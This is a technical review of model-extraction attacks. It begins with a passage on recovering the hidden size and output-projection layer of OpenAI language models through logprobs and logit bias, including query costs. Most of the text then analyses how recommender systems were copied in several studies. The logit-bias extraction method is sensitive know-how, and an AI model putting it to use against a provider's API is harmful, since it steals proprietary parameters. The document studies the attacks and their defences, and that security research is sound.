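| (1, 2) | 1, 2, 3, −1 |
| (2, 1) | 2, 1, 3, 1 |
| (3, 3) | 3, 3, 6, 0 |

The attacker sees only the scores. The third list of scores is the sum of the first two, so it adds no information. Any other prompt would also give a linear combination of the first two lists, because the hidden vector has only two entries. To find h, the number of entries in the hidden vector, the attacker sends prompts until each new list is a linear combination of earlier ones, then counts the independent lists.

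In a real model, rounding prevents any answer from being an exact combination of others. The researchers therefore used singular values, which measure how much the answers vary in each independent direction, and looked for the point where these values drop sharply. This gave h to within one on five of six open models. The exception was GPT-2 Small, which has 768 dimensions but effectively uses only 757, the number the attack found.

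The same answers also give W, up to a linear transformation. If the attacker writes the first two lists of scores side by side as columns, the rows are (1, 2), (2, 1), (3, 3) and (−1, 1). These differ from the rows of W, but the third is still the sum of the first two, and the fourth is still the first minus the second. With this matrix, the hidden vectors (1, 0) and (0, 1) would produce the first two answers. The attacker cannot tell from any query which of the two matrices the model contains, because the earlier layers could be producing either set of hidden vectors.

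### Getting the scores from OpenAI's interface

No commercial service that the researchers knew of returned every token's score. OpenAI's interface returned the logarithms of the probabilities for the top five tokens. It also let customers set a logit bias, a number added to a chosen token's score, for example to make the model use a particular word. The researchers could work out every token's score by combining these two features.

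The attacker picks a prompt and uses its most likely token as a reference. They add a large bias to four other tokens, which pushes them into the top five alongside the reference. If the bias is 20 and a promoted token's log-probability comes back 15 higher than the reference's, subtracting the bias shows that the token's score is 5 below the reference's. Each query covers four tokens, so a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens takes about 25,000 queries per prompt. Finding h alone takes fewer queries, because the attacker needs the scores of only slightly more than h tokens.

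With OpenAI's permission, the researchers tested five of its models:

| Model | Value of h | Cost of finding h | Cost of recovering W |
|---|---|---|---|
| ada | 1,024 | $1 | $4 |
| babbage | 2,048 | $2 | $12 |
| babbage-002 | 1,536 | $2 | $12 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct | withheld | $200 | $2,000 (estimate) |
| gpt-3.5-turbo-1106 | withheld | $800 | $8,000 (estimate) |

OpenAI confirmed that all five values of h were correct and asked the researchers not to publish the last two. Finding h took fewer than 2 million queries for ada and fewer than 40 million for each GPT-3.5 model. The researchers also recovered W for ada and babbage. After they aligned each recovered matrix with the real one using the best linear transformation, the typical error per entry was below 0.001. They then deleted the data. Google's PaLM-2 was vulnerable to the same attack.

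The attack exposes only a small part of such a model. In the smallest LLaMA, W would hold about 131 million of roughly 7 billion parameters, less than 2%. The value of h is also a clue to a model's overall size, which OpenAI and Google had kept secret. Carlini and colleagues saw no immediate practical use for the stolen layer and no obvious way to extend the attack to earlier layers.

After the researchers reported the attack, OpenAI and Google both changed their interfaces to block it or make it more expensive. The paper describes the changes only as similar to its own proposals, which include removing the logit bias, replacing it with a list of forbidden tokens, and refusing requests that combine a bias with log-probabilities. Hiding the log-probabilities would not be enough, because an attacker can raise a token's bias until that token becomes the most likely, then work out its score from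 the bias required. The best version of this method took 3.7 queries per score, compared with a quarter of a query when log-probabilities were available.

If a recommender returned scores for its whole catalogue, and those scores were plain inner products, a visitor could find the dimension of its vectors by counting the linearly independent lists of scores. A top-k list without scores prevents this, and a shopping site has no reason to let visitors add a bias to chosen products.

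### Training a substitute

When attackers can't solve for the weights, they can still train a surrogate model on the target's answers. This works with any architecture and any kind of output, but nothing guarantees how closely the copy will match the target.

Two early studies showed that an attacker can copy a model using inputs that bear little resemblance to its training data. Knockoff Nets, from Orekondy and colleagues in 2019, copied image classifiers by sending them photographs largely unrelated to their task. In 2020, Krishna and colleagues copied language systems built on BERT, a public Google model, with queries that included nonsensical random sequences of words. They also started from a public, pretrained language model, so the surrogate could already process English and only needed training on the target's particular task.

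It is difficult to say from the published studies how well substitute training works in general. Oliynyk and colleagues found 97 papers on copying a model's behaviour, but concluded that only a small fraction of the results for image classifiers, the most studied targets, can be compared with one another. Besides the differences in what attackers know, they give several reasons:

- Few papers state their assumptions about the attacker, so the reviewers had to infer most of them from the experiments. Some papers do state assumptions but then run experiments that don't match them.
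- Papers measure success differently, and many leave out important measures. Some report only transferability, the share of adversarial examples made for the surrogate that also fool the target. That says little about whether the surrogate can do the target's job.
- Most papers overlook the effect of pretraining. If an attacker starts from a network that has already learned from similar images, some of the surrogate's accuracy comes from that earlier training and not from the target's answers.

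Surrogate accuracy and query count alone are not enough to tell which of two attacks is better, or which one a defence should be tested against. Suppose two papers each report a surrogate with 90% accuracy after 50,000 queries. In the first, the attacker had photographs from the same source as the target's training data and started from a pretrained network, and the target's accuracy was 91%. In the second, the attacker used unrelated photographs and an untrained network, and the target's accuracy was 99%. A fairer comparison would give both attackers the same target, data and starting network, and report accuracy and fidelity at several query counts.

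Oliynyk and colleagues found that research outside image classification is too scattered to support general conclusions about how to evaluate attacks. Recommenders are among the other fields they mention.

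## Copying a recommender without its data: the 2021 experiments

After Knockoff Nets and the attacks on BERT, Yue and colleagues tried substitute training on sequential recommenders in 2021. Zhao and colleagues describe this as the first attack on recommenders to use invented data. The attack trains a surrogate, with its own weights, to produce lists similar to the recommender's. It doesn't recover the recommender's weights, although Yue and colleagues write about stealing them.

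The attacker in these experiments has no click histories from the target's training data and no statistics about the items, including their popularity. A real attacker would often know more, since many shops publish bestseller lists and review counts. Other assumptions favour the attacker. The target accepts any history made of items from its catalogue and returns its top 100 items in order, without scores, although a real shop seldom shows a visitor 100 ranked items. In the main experiments the attacker also knows the target's architecture, so a SASRec surrogate copies a SASRec target.

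The researchers themselves trained the target models on public data. Their extraction script, *distill.py*, loads the target from a file on the same computer, so no query had to get past a login page or a rate limit. The experiments therefore test how much the lists reveal, but not whether a live platform would let anyone collect them.

### Inventing the click histories

The simplest way to invent a history is to pick every item at random from the whole catalogue. On a games site, this might produce a chess program, then a horror game, then a farming simulator. The attacker saves the target's list of recommendations after each click. The lists are genuine, but they are based on histories that hardly any real person would produce.

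Yue and colleagues' alternative uses the target itself to make the histories more realistic. A sequential recommender's list is already a set of plausible next clicks. Autoregressive querying builds a history from these suggestions:

1. Pick a random item from the catalogue as the first click.
2. Save the target's list of 100 recommendations.
3. Pick one item from that list at random and add it to the history.
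4. Send the longer history, save the new list and pick again.
5. Stop when the history reaches a fixed length, then start another one from a new random item.

Suppose the first click is the film *Alien*, and the target's list includes *Aliens*, *The Terminator* and *Blade Runner*. The attacker picks *Blade Runner* at random, submits *Alien* followed by *Blade Runner*, and picks again from the list the target returns. The choice is random because always taking the first item would give the same history every time from the same starting film. Favouring items near the top worked about as well as treating all 100 equally.

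The researchers compared how often each item appeared in the invented histories and in the real training data. Autoregressive histories matched the real data much better than random ones did, but they were still far from realistic. Wang, Su and colleagues later found in *Sim4Rec* that these histories were repetitive and leaned heavily towards popular items, and that some consisted of little more than one item repeated. This follows from the method, because a recommender tends to suggest popular items and the attacker feeds its suggestions back to it.

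### Training on lists without scores

The attacker now has thousands of histories, with a list for each step. To get more training examples from them, the researchers cut each history into progressively longer pieces (the first two clicks, the first three, and so on) and trained the surrogate on every piece.

Ordinary distillation trains the surrogate to match the target's probabilities, which aren't available here. The surrogate does have scores of its own, so the researchers designed a loss, the number that training tries to reduce, which checks whether those scores would produce the target's list. It has two parts:

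- ordering term = 1/(k − 1) × Σ max(0, s(rᵢ₊₁) − s(rᵢ) + λ₁), summed over the k − 1 neighbouring pairs
- negative term = 1/k × Σ max(0, s(nᵢ) − s(rᵢ) + λ₂), summed over the k listed items

Here r₁ to rₖ are the items on the target's list, in order, and s is the surrogate's score for an item. The items n₁ to nₖ are drawn at random from the catalogue to represent the items not on the list. The ordering term penalises the surrogate unless each listed item scores higher than the next one by at least the margin λ₁. The negative term penalises it unless each listed item scores higher than the random item paired with it by at least the margin λ₂.

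For example, the target might return the list C, A from a catalogue of four items. The surrogate scores A at 1.2, B at 0.9, C at 0.8 and D at 0.1, so its own list would be A, B. Both margins are 0.5.

- There is one neighbouring pair, C and A. C should be ahead by 0.5 but is behind by 0.4, so the ordering term is 1.2 − 0.8 + 0.5 = 0.9.
- The unlisted items are B and D. Pairing B with C gives 0.9 − 0.8 + 0.5 = 0.6. Pairing D with A gives 0.1 − 1.2 + 0.5 = −0.6, which counts as zero because A is already far enough ahead. The negative term is the average of 0.6 and 0, or 0.3.

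The total loss is 1.2. Training reduces it by changing the surrogate's weights so that C's score rises and A's and B's fall. Suppose the scores become C 1.0, A 0.9, B 0.6 and D 0.1. The surrogate's list now matches the target's (C, A), but the loss is still 0.45 because some of the gaps are smaller than the margin. If the scores then become C 1.5, A 1.0, B 0.4 and D 0.1, every required gap is at least 0.5 and the loss is zero.

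The attacker has to choose the margins, since a ranked list doesn't show how far apart the target's scores are. For the film data the researchers set λ₁ to 0.75. To bring the ordering term to zero on a list of 100 films, the surrogate would have to score each film at least 0.75 points above the next, and so the first at least 74.25 points above the last. The target's own scores may be spaced quite differently, so the surrogate's scores are useful for ranking items but not as estimates of the target's scores. The ordering term also gives all 99 neighbouring pairs the same weight, although only nine of them lie within the top ten, the part of the list that Agreement@10 measures.

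### Nine targets and their copies

The researchers used three public datasets and treated each rating or review as a click:

| Dataset | Users | Items | Average history | Share of all user–item pairs that occur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M (film ratings) | 6,040 | 3,416 | 166 | 4.84% |
| Steam (game reviews) | 334,542 | 13,046 | 13 | 0.10% |
| Amazon Beauty (product reviews) | 40,226 | 54,542 | 9 | 0.02% |

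The researchers trained NARM, SASRec and BERT4Rec models as targets on each dataset. They copied each target twice, once with 5,000 random histories and once with 5,000 autoregressive ones. They tested the copies on real users' histories, holding back each user's last item for the copies to predict.

| Dataset and model | Recall@10, target | Recall@10, random copy | Recall@10, autoregressive copy | Agreement@10, random copy | Agreement@10, autoregressive copy |
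|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, NARM | 0.820 | 0.809 | 0.812 | 0.605 | 0.747 |
| MovieLens, SASRec | 0.817 | 0.796 | 0.802 | 0.516 | 0.662 |
| MovieLens, BERT4Rec | 0.806 | 0.794 | 0.791 | 0.488 | 0.593 |
| Steam, NARM | 0.848 | 0.849 | 0.806 | 0.642 | 0.722 |
| Steam, SASRec | 0.850 | 0.802 | 0.805 | 0.556 | 0.702 |
| Steam, BERT4Rec | 0.846 | 0.838 | 0.793 | 0.490 | 0.667 |
| Beauty, NARM | 0.518 | 0.477 | 0.380 | 0.511 | 0.425 |
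| Beauty, SASRec | 0.494 | 0.459 | 0.505 | 0.213 | 0.357 |
| Beauty, BERT4Rec | 0.515 | 0.352 | 0.454 | 0.043 | 0.291 |

Average Agreement@10 was 0.574 with autoregressive histories and 0.452 with random ones. The closest copy, of NARM on MovieLens, shared about seven and a half of the target's top ten films. The worst autoregressive copy, of BERT4Rec on Beauty, shared about three products in ten. Even that is far above chance, because two random lists of ten products from such a large catalogue would share an item only about once in 500 tries. The first item was harder to match. On average, copies made with autoregressive histories put the same item first as the target just under half the time, and those made with random histories did so about a third of the time.

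Autoregressive histories gave higher agreement than random histories in eight of the nine cases. The exception was NARM on Beauty, where random histories did better on both measures.

Recall@10 averaged 0.724 for the targets, 0.686 for the copies trained on random histories, and 0.683 for those trained on realistic, autoregressively generated ones. The copies therefore averaged about 94.5% of the targets' recall, and realistic histories brought no advantage by this measure. Yue and colleagues attribute this to how heavily a sequential recommender's list depends on the latest click. Even a nonsensical history gets a list that suits its last item, so the copy learns which items tend to follow which. That is enough to guess many people's next item, but reproducing the whole list also requires knowing how the target weighs the earlier clicks.

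### Why Recall holds up when the lists differ

The SASRec copy on Beauty had a slightly higher Recall@10 than its target, 0.505 against 0.494, although the two models' top-10 lists had fewer than four in ten items in common. Part of the reason is that Recall@10 depends only on whether each person's list includes one particular item.

The sampled test also helped, because it ranked each person's true next item against only 100 random ones. If the true item ranks r-th in a catalogue of n items, each random item outranks it with probability (r − 1)/(n − 1), according to Krichene and Rendle's *On Sampled Metrics for Item Recommendation*.

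On Beauty, which has by far the largest catalogue, this makes the test very lenient. Suppose the target ranks a customer's next purchase 5th and the copy ranks it 2,000th. A random product has a 1,999/54,541, or 3.7%, chance of outranking that purchase in the copy, so about four of 100 random products would. The copy would still get credit for a correct top-ten recommendation more than 99% of the time.

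Dallmann, Zoller and Hotho (2021), in *A Case Study on Sampling Strategies for Evaluating Neural Sequential Item Recommendation*, trained their own versions of the same three models on the same datasets and measured Recall@10 both ways. The ranges cover the three models:

| Dataset | Against 100 random items | Against all items |
|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | 0.763–0.798 | 0.160–0.202 |
| Steam | 0.826–0.861 | 0.183–0.215 |
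| Beauty | 0.417–0.425 | 0.027–0.036 |

On Beauty, the product that a customer chose next was in the top ten from the whole catalogue only about 3% of the time. The two tests also rank the models differently. BERT4Rec had the highest Recall@10 of the three on Beauty when tested against random items and the lowest when tested against the whole catalogue. A copy that keeps 95% of its target's sampled Recall may therefore keep a higher or lower share of the Recall that customers would experience.

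Agreement@10 doesn't seem to have this problem, because the researchers presumably compared top tens drawn from the whole catalogue. If they had drawn both lists from the same 101 items, two unrelated models would have an agreement of about 0.1 by chance, but the lowest agreement they report is 0.043.

Another reason to be cautious about the 94.5% is that a simple popularity list scored 0.72 on Steam in Kang and McAuley's tests. Yue and colleagues' NARM target scored 0.848 on Steam, and its autoregressive copy scored 0.806. The copy kept 95% of the target's Recall but only about two-thirds of its lead over the popularity list. The comparison is rough because the two teams prepared the Steam data differently, but that lead is the part of the target's performance that a rival couldn't get from a bestseller chart.

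A copy that produces a different list can still be a good recommender, because many different lists can be equally good. In *Rank List Sensitivity of Recommender Systems to Interaction Perturbations*, Oh, Ustun and colleagues (2022) removed one randomly chosen interaction from the training data and retrained the model, keeping everything else fixed, including the random starting values. This time, Recall@10 was measured by ranking the true item against the whole catalogue, and it changed by at most 0.0032 across four recommenders. Yet the ranked lists changed drastically for all users, not just the one whose data had been altered.

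If the owner retrained the NARM model on MovieLens, the new version would probably not agree perfectly with the old one either. Jagielski and colleagues' clothing classifiers agreed on only 93% of images, even after training on the same answers. It would be fair to compare the copy's 0.747 with the agreement between two versions of the target that the owner had trained separately. If that agreement were 0.80, the copy would be nearly as close to the target as one could reasonably expect.

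A rival who only wants a working recommender would therefore have done just as well with random histories. The higher agreement helps an attacker who wants to use the copy to work out which clicks would promote a product on the target.

### Five thousand histories, a million lists

The budget of 5,000 counts histories, and the researchers' script likewise asks the user to enter a number of sequences. But autoregressive querying needs a new list at every step, since the attacker can't choose the next click without seeing it. The histories were 200 clicks long on MovieLens and 50 on the other two datasets, which gives these totals:

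| Dataset | Histories | Clicks in each | Lists | Interactions in the real dataset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens-1M | 5,000 | 200 | about 1,000,000 | 1.0 million |
| Steam | 5,000 | 50 | about 250,000 | 4.2 million |
| Beauty | 5,000 | 50 | about 250,000 | 354,000 |

On MovieLens, the attacker thus collected about as many lists as the entire dataset had ratings, and each list ranked 100 films, whereas a rating covers only one. The attack did not use the owner's data, but it used a comparable amount of data from the target. On Steam it needed far less, about one list for every 17 real interactions.

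The unit makes a large difference to the cost. At Amazon's 2016 price, 5,000 queries would cost 50 cents and a million would cost $100. Even $100 is cheap, but recommenders seldom have a paid interface that answers requests as fast as a customer can send them. An attacker who clicked through a website once every five seconds would need about 58 days to collect a million lists in a single session, or 14 hours with 100 accounts running at once. The platform would also be more likely to notice a million page loads than 5,000.

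Random querying doesn't have to take this many queries. If the interface accepts a complete history, an attacker who chooses all the clicks in advance can request only the final list. In the experiments, the researchers saved a list after every click for both methods, so the comparison was fair.

Yue and colleagues suggest that autoregressive histories would also be hard to detect because they resemble real behaviour, but they didn't test this against a detector. A visitor who is as likely to click the 90th recommendation as the first would stand out on most sites, though the attacker could easily favour the top of the list. The repetition that Wang and colleagues found would be harder to reconcile with the claim that these histories resemble real behaviour.

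In some cases, the attacker can stop well before 5,000 histories. Yue and colleagues found that agreement rose quickly with the first histories and that further ones eventually added little. Wang and colleagues reran the attack with a budget of 1,000, which they also seem to count in histories. For NARM, Agreement@10 on MovieLens was 0.689, compared with 0.747 in the original experiment with 5,000. SASRec's agreement fell more, from 0.662 to 0.502 on MovieLens and from 0.357 to 0.125 on Beauty. Some of these differences may come from the reimplementation rather than the smaller budget.

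### Sparse data and large catalogues

All three models were hardest to copy on Beauty, and Yue and colleagues suspected sparse data was the reason. Customers had reviewed an average of nine products each, out of more than 54,000. To test this, they made denser versions of the dataset by repeatedly removing users and products with fewer than k interactions until there were no more to remove. They then trained new target models on these versions and copied each one using 5,000 autoregressive histories.

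As k rose from 5 to 8, Agreement@10 increased from 0.651 to 0.791 for SASRec and from 0.561 to 0.717 for BERT4Rec. For NARM, it rose from 0.559 to 0.726 at k = 7, then fell to 0.690 at k = 8. Even the version with k = 5 gave much better copies than the original dataset, on which SASRec's agreement was 0.357.

These results fit the researchers' explanation but don't rule out another. Removing rare products makes the data denser, but it also shrinks the catalogue, and a smaller catalogue is easier to cover with a fixed number of clicks. In the main experiments, the attacker made an average of about 290 clicks per film on MovieLens, 19 per game on Steam and fewer than five per product on Beauty. Because autoregressive histories favour popular items, many Beauty products may never have appeared in a history, and the surrogate would have had to predict what follows them without any examples.

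Zhao and colleagues found evidence of this when they reran the attack with 5,000 histories. Autoregressive querying beat random querying for all three models on Steam, as it had in 2021, but did worse for all three on Beauty, where agreement for NARM was 0.321 with autoregressive histories and 0.626 with random ones. After about 50 rounds of autoregressive querying, the NARM target recommended almost no products that it hadn't recommended before. Random querying doesn't have this limit because it can start from any product in the catalogue at every step. Later data-free methods aim to combine realistic histories with wider coverage.

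The two studies also report different results for random querying. For BERT4Rec on Beauty, Yue and colleagues report an agreement of 0.043 and Zhao and colleagues report 0.701, with the same number of histories and list length. A gap that large must come from differences in how the teams trained the targets or the copies, so the Beauty figures are poor evidence of how safe a large, sparse catalogue is. The Steam results are more consistent, with autoregressive copies reaching 0.667 to 0.722 in the first study and 0.729 to 0.763 in the second.

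### Guessing the architecture

Yue and colleagues used each of the three architectures to copy all three targets. NARM surrogates agreed most closely with their targets on average, with an Agreement@10 of 0.597 across the datasets, compared with 0.548 for SASRec and 0.471 for BERT4Rec. An attacker who always used NARM would have done slightly better than one who always matched the target's architecture, which averaged 0.574.

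Later experiments make the choice of architecture look more important. With a budget of 1,000, Wang and colleagues tried NARM and SASRec as both target and surrogate on the three datasets. The surrogate that shared the target's architecture was the closer copy in all six comparisons. When the target was a SASRec model trained on Steam, a SASRec surrogate reached 0.502 and a NARM surrogate only 0.187. Zhao and colleagues, who used their own method of inventing histories, also got the closest copies when the architectures matched. They recommend keeping the architecture secret.

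Keeping the model's design secret would protect the owner only partly, because the attacker can train one surrogate of each design on the same lists and keep the one closest to the owner's model, as with the simple models of 2016.

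## Copying a recommender with a rival's own data

The attacker in the 2021 experiments had to invent every click. A competing film service or shop already has its own customers and may offer many of the same items. In *Model Stealing Attack against Recommender System*, Zhu, Fan and colleagues (2023) tested how closely such a rival could copy a recommender.

Their attacker starts with up to three things:

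- Target data: the histories of some of the target's own users, amounting to 10% of its training data.
- Auxiliary data: the histories of other people, who chose from the same items but whom the target never trained on.
- Lists: the target's top 50 items, in order and without scores, for each user in the 10%.

The targets are older designs than the sequential recommenders of 2021. They store a vector for every user, so an attacker can't submit an invented history and get a list of recommendations back. The attacker has to obtain the list for an existing user, which in practice means getting into that person's account or persuading them to share what they see.

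The attacker therefore makes few queries. Zhu and colleagues split MovieLens's 6,040 users in half, with one half for the target and the other for the auxiliary data. If the 10% is counted in users, the attacker has about 302 people's histories and collects about 302 lists. The 2021 attack collected about a million lists on the same dataset.

### Learning from the histories

The simplest version of the attack, PTD (for "partial target data"), trains an ordinary recommender on the 10% without using the lists. It relies on the target having learned from the same choices.

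The training uses a loss from Bayesian Personalized Ranking, or BPR, which compares two items at a time. One is an item the user chose (p), and the other is a randomly drawn item that the user did not choose (n). With r for the copy's scores, the loss is

−ln σ(r_p − r_n), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^−z)

If both items have the same score, the loss is 0.69. It falls to 0.13 if the chosen item is ahead by 2 and rises to 1.31 if it is behind by 1. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, which suits a model that ranks items.

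### Mixing in the rival's item vectors

With so few users, many items have hardly any data. In the Steam dataset that Zhu and colleagues used, the 10% is about 1,270 players with 12 games each, or roughly four interactions per game. The auxiliary half has ten times as many players, so it should give much better item vectors.

The version called PTA therefore begins by training a separate model on the auxiliary data and keeping its item vectors. Each item then has two vectors, q_a from the auxiliary data and q_c from the copy's own training on the target data. The copy combines them differently for each user. Where p is the user's vector and ⊙ means multiplying matching entries, it computes

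- α = w · ReLU(p ⊙ q_c) + b
- β = w · ReLU(p ⊙ q_a) + b

and turns these into weights that add up to 1:

- weight on q_c = e^α / (e^α + e^β)
- weight on q_a = e^β / (e^α + e^β)

Training sets the numbers in w and b. This is a small attention mechanism, like the ones that weigh earlier clicks in NARM and SASRec.

Suppose a user has the vector (1, 2), and a film has the copy's own vector q_c = (1, 0) and the auxiliary vector q_a = (0.5, 1). If w is (1, 1) and b is 0, then α is 1 and β is 2.5. The weights are 0.18 and 0.82, which give a combined film vector of about (0.59, 0.82) and a score of 2.23. The film would have scored 1 with q_c alone and 2.5 with q_a alone.

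The auxiliary vectors stay fixed while the copy trains its user vectors and its own item vectors. Keeping them fixed seems to matter. When Zhu and colleagues used the auxiliary vectors only as starting values that training could change, agreement with one MovieLens target was 0.281, barely above the 0.275 reached without auxiliary data. The attention version, which keeps them fixed, reached 0.527. A few hundred histories may be enough to place each user among items whose vectors are already good, but too few to improve those vectors.

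### Adding the target's lists

PTQ trains the PTD copy further on the target's lists, and PTAQ does the same with the PTA copy. As in 2021, one part of the loss covers the order of the listed items and the other ranks them above random unlisted ones. The second part still uses a fixed margin, here 0.5, but the first now applies the BPR loss to each neighbouring pair. The change made little difference, as the full attack scored between 0.639 and 0.651 against one MovieLens target with four combinations of the two kinds of loss.

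### The results

Zhu and colleagues attacked three kinds of recommender. The first, also called BPR, scores items by inner products and trains with the loss above. NCF (neural collaborative filtering) replaces the inner product with a neural network. LMF (logistic matrix factorization) uses the inner product to estimate the probability that a user will choose an item. They used the MovieLens and Steam datasets, as well as Ta-feng, a record of purchases at a Chinese grocery store.

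The table gives the agreement between the target's and the copy's top 50:

| Dataset and target | Lists only | Histories (PTD) | Histories and lists (PTQ) | Histories and auxiliary data (PTA) | All three (PTAQ) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, BPR | 0.053 | 0.499 | 0.511 | 0.628 | 0.651 |
| MovieLens, NCF | 0.273 | 0.363 | 0.363 | 0.440 | 0.441 |
| MovieLens, LMF | 0.049 | 0.275 | 0.287 | 0.527 | 0.563 |
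| Ta-feng, BPR | 0.060 | 0.472 | 0.485 | 0.514 | 0.514 |
| Ta-feng, NCF | 0.440 | 0.653 | 0.752 | 0.655 | 0.769 |
| Ta-feng, LMF | 0.237 | 0.454 | 0.799 | 0.549 | 0.804 |
| Steam, BPR | 0.356 | 0.777 | 0.928 | 0.896 | 0.948 |
| Steam, NCF | 0.871 | 0.851 | 0.981 | 0.890 | 0.983 |
| Steam, LMF | 0.372 | 0.018 | 0.249 | 0.682 | 0.955 |

Average agreement across the nine targets was 0.48 with histories alone, 0.59 with lists added, 0.64 with auxiliary data added and 0.74 with both. On MovieLens, almost all the improvement came from the auxiliary data. Zhu and colleagues suggest that MovieLens users' long histories already contain most of what the lists could add. On Ta-feng, the lists helped more than the auxiliary data for two of the three targets.

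The small differences on MovieLens may be due to chance. Every MovieLens figure is a multiple of 1/1,500, which suggests that the researchers compared only about 30 lists of 50 films. The gain from 0.499 to 0.511 would then amount to 18 films.

Part of the largest jump in the table, from 0.018 to 0.955 for LMF on Steam, probably comes from the extra data fixing a training run that had failed. The copy trained on histories had learned almost nothing, since two random lists of 50 games from this catalogue would have an agreement of about 0.012. Sparse data can't be the whole reason, because the BPR copy reached 0.777 with the same histories. Training on the histories first seems to have left the LMF copy in a bad state, because the lists alone gave 0.372, more than the lists and histories together.

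### The comparison with the 2021 attack

The "lists only" column, which Zhu and colleagues present as the 2021 attack, is a reduced version of that attack. The original was built for sequential recommenders and invents user histories, which the targets here don't accept. The researchers therefore removed that part and kept the 2021 way of learning from lists, training the copy only on about 300 lists from the same 10% of users. The full method beats this reduced version by 0.651 to 0.053 on MovieLens BPR, but the 0.053 doesn't measure how well a data-free attack works in its intended setting.

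A fairer test used three sequential targets on MovieLens: SASRec, GRU4Rec (a recurrent network) and STAMP, which gives extra weight to the latest clicks. Here the 2021 attack could invent histories and had up to 30 times as many queries as the rival:

| Target | 2021 attack, 30 times the queries | Histories (PTD) | All three (PTAQ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SASRec | 0.513 | 0.568 | 0.617 |
| STAMP | 0.444 | 0.395 | 0.471 |
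| GRU4Rec | 0.139 | 0.443 | 0.501 |

The rival still did better on all three, but by much less on two of them. The 2021 attack's results were also erratic. Against SASRec, agreement was 0.062 with 20 times the queries and 0.490 with 25 times. Against STAMP, it fell from 0.296 to 0.097 when the attacker had 50% more queries. A steady lack of information would not produce these jumps, so the baseline may instead have been poorly trained.

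In one case, the lists-only copy did better than the copy trained on real histories, reaching 0.871 against NCF on Steam. The most likely explanation is that this target showed many players nearly the same games, so a copy could score well by learning one common list. *Connecting User and Item Perspectives in Popularity Debiasing for Collaborative Recommendation* (Boratto, Fenu and Marras, 2020) found that BPR and a version of NCF both lean strongly towards popular items. But NCF doesn't always do this. *Reenvisioning Collaborative Filtering vs Matrix Factorization* (2021) found that the same version of NCF recommended a wider range of films on MovieLens than any other model tested.

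If the explanation is right, the agreement of 0.983 for the full attack on Steam is weak evidence of how well the copy learned individual tastes. A simple check would be to compare the target's lists for two different players. If the lists already shared 85% of their games, an agreement of 0.98 would be much less impressive.

The copy can also serve only the users whose histories the attacker holds, because it has no vectors for anyone else. An attacker who can query the target for those users could just save the lists it returns. To serve its own customers, the rival would have to train vectors for them too, and the experiments don't test how closely the resulting lists would match the target's. They also don't report whether the copy recommends better than a model the rival could have trained on its own data, which is the comparison a competitor would care about most.

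### How much a real rival's data would help

In these experiments, the "rival's" data is the other half of the target's own dataset. Both halves come from users who visited the same site in the same period and saw the same catalogue, and their choices were recorded in the same way. Data from two competing companies would differ in all these respects.

Many membership inference attacks, which try to find out whether a particular person's data was used to train a model, also begin with a copy of the target. Chi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Shadow-Free Membership Inference Attacks*, criticise researchers for often taking the same shortcut of treating part of the target's dataset as the attacker's. They report that when the data comes from elsewhere and the attacker doesn't know the architecture, accuracy drops sharply, sometimes to the level of guessing. The drop isn't always that large.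 *Membership Inference Attacks Against Recommender Systems* (2021) reports scores of 0.710 and 0.747 with a different dataset and architecture, where guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect attack scores 1.

Studies of cross-domain recommendation, which use one service's data to improve another's recommender, give more direct evidence of how much a rival's data helps. In *Graph Factorization Machines for Cross-Domain Recommendation*, Xi, Zhuang and colleagues (2020) used data from separate companies that offered some of the same films. Adding data from Tencent Video raised the Recall@10 of their recommender for iQIYI, another Chinese video site, from 0.582 to 0.654, measured against 99 random films. Adding data from MovieLens raised the score of their Netflix recommender only from 0.608 to 0.625, although the MovieLens data had 58 times as many interactions. An NCF model that simply shared its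 film vectors between MovieLens and Netflix scored 0.554, compared with 0.584 without sharing, a difference within the margin of error.

Lu, Zhong and colleagues (2012), in *Selective Transfer Learning for Cross Domain Recommendation*, warn that using another site's ratings without selecting among them can do harm. Their example is a local music site that borrows ratings of traditional songs from an international one, where many listeners don't know the tradition. Both studies measured accuracy, and neither tried to copy a target. Still, they suggest that a real rival would gain less than Zhu and colleagues' attacker did, and that the gain would depend heavily on the two companies.

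The rival may not need an identical catalogue, however. Zhu and colleagues reduced the overlap in items between the two halves to as little as 10%, and the auxiliary data still helped noticeably. A much smaller amount of auxiliary data also helped.

### A little real data for a sequential recommender

Zhang and Liu (2024), in *Few-shot Model Extraction Attacks against Sequential Recommender Systems*, gave the 2021 attacker up to 10% of the target's training data. They used these real histories only to make the invented ones more realistic, and didn't train the copy on them.

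Real people sometimes pick from the recommendations, as autoregressive querying does, and sometimes go elsewhere in the catalogue, as random querying does. Zhang and Liu's method tries to learn when they do which:

1. Cut each real history into pieces and ask the target for a list after each piece.
2. Check whether the person's real next choice was on that list. If someone watched *Alien* and then *Blade Runner*, and the target's list after *Alien* includes *Blade Runner*, the piece counts as following the person's known interests. If they then watched a romantic comedy that wasn't on the next list, that piece counts as exploring.
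3. Train one small model to predict from a history whether the next choice will come from the list or from the rest of the catalogue.
4. Train another to predict which listed item the person will pick.
5. Use both models to build the invented histories, one click at a time.

They also added a repair loss to the 2021 loss, to correct items that the copy ranks too low or too high. Suppose a film is 20th on the target's list but 33rd on the copy's. The repair loss goes down the copy's list from 20th place to the first film that isn't on the target's list, and pushes the misplaced film's score above that film's.

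The datasets, the three architectures, the lists of 100 items and the budget of 5,000 histories were the same as in 2021. Agreement@10 was as follows:

| Dataset and model | Random histories | Autoregressive histories | With 10% of the real data |
|---|---|---|---|
| MovieLens, NARM | 0.605 | 0.740 | 0.752 |
| MovieLens, SASRec | 0.512 | 0.664 | 0.733 |
| MovieLens, BERT4Rec | 0.490 | 0.605 | 0.609 |
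| Steam, NARM | 0.635 | 0.698 | 0.769 |
| Steam, SASRec | 0.561 | 0.704 | 0.711 |
| Steam, BERT4Rec | 0.482 | 0.664 | 0.669 |
| Beauty, NARM | 0.501 | 0.410 | 0.651 |
| Beauty, SASRec | 0.211 | 0.361 | 0.371 |
| Beauty, BERT4Rec | 0.051 | 0.285 | 0.520 |

The average rose from 0.570 with autoregressive histories to 0.643. The gain was about 0.01 or less in five of the nine cases. The two largest gains were on Beauty, where the catalogue is very large and autoregressive querying had stopped reaching new products.

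The repair loss contributed hardly any of this. For NARM on MovieLens, agreement was 0.749 without it and 0.752 with the best settings. The amount of real data didn't matter much either. For NARM on Beauty, 1% of the data, or about 400 customers, gave agreement of 0.618, compared with 0.648 for 10%.

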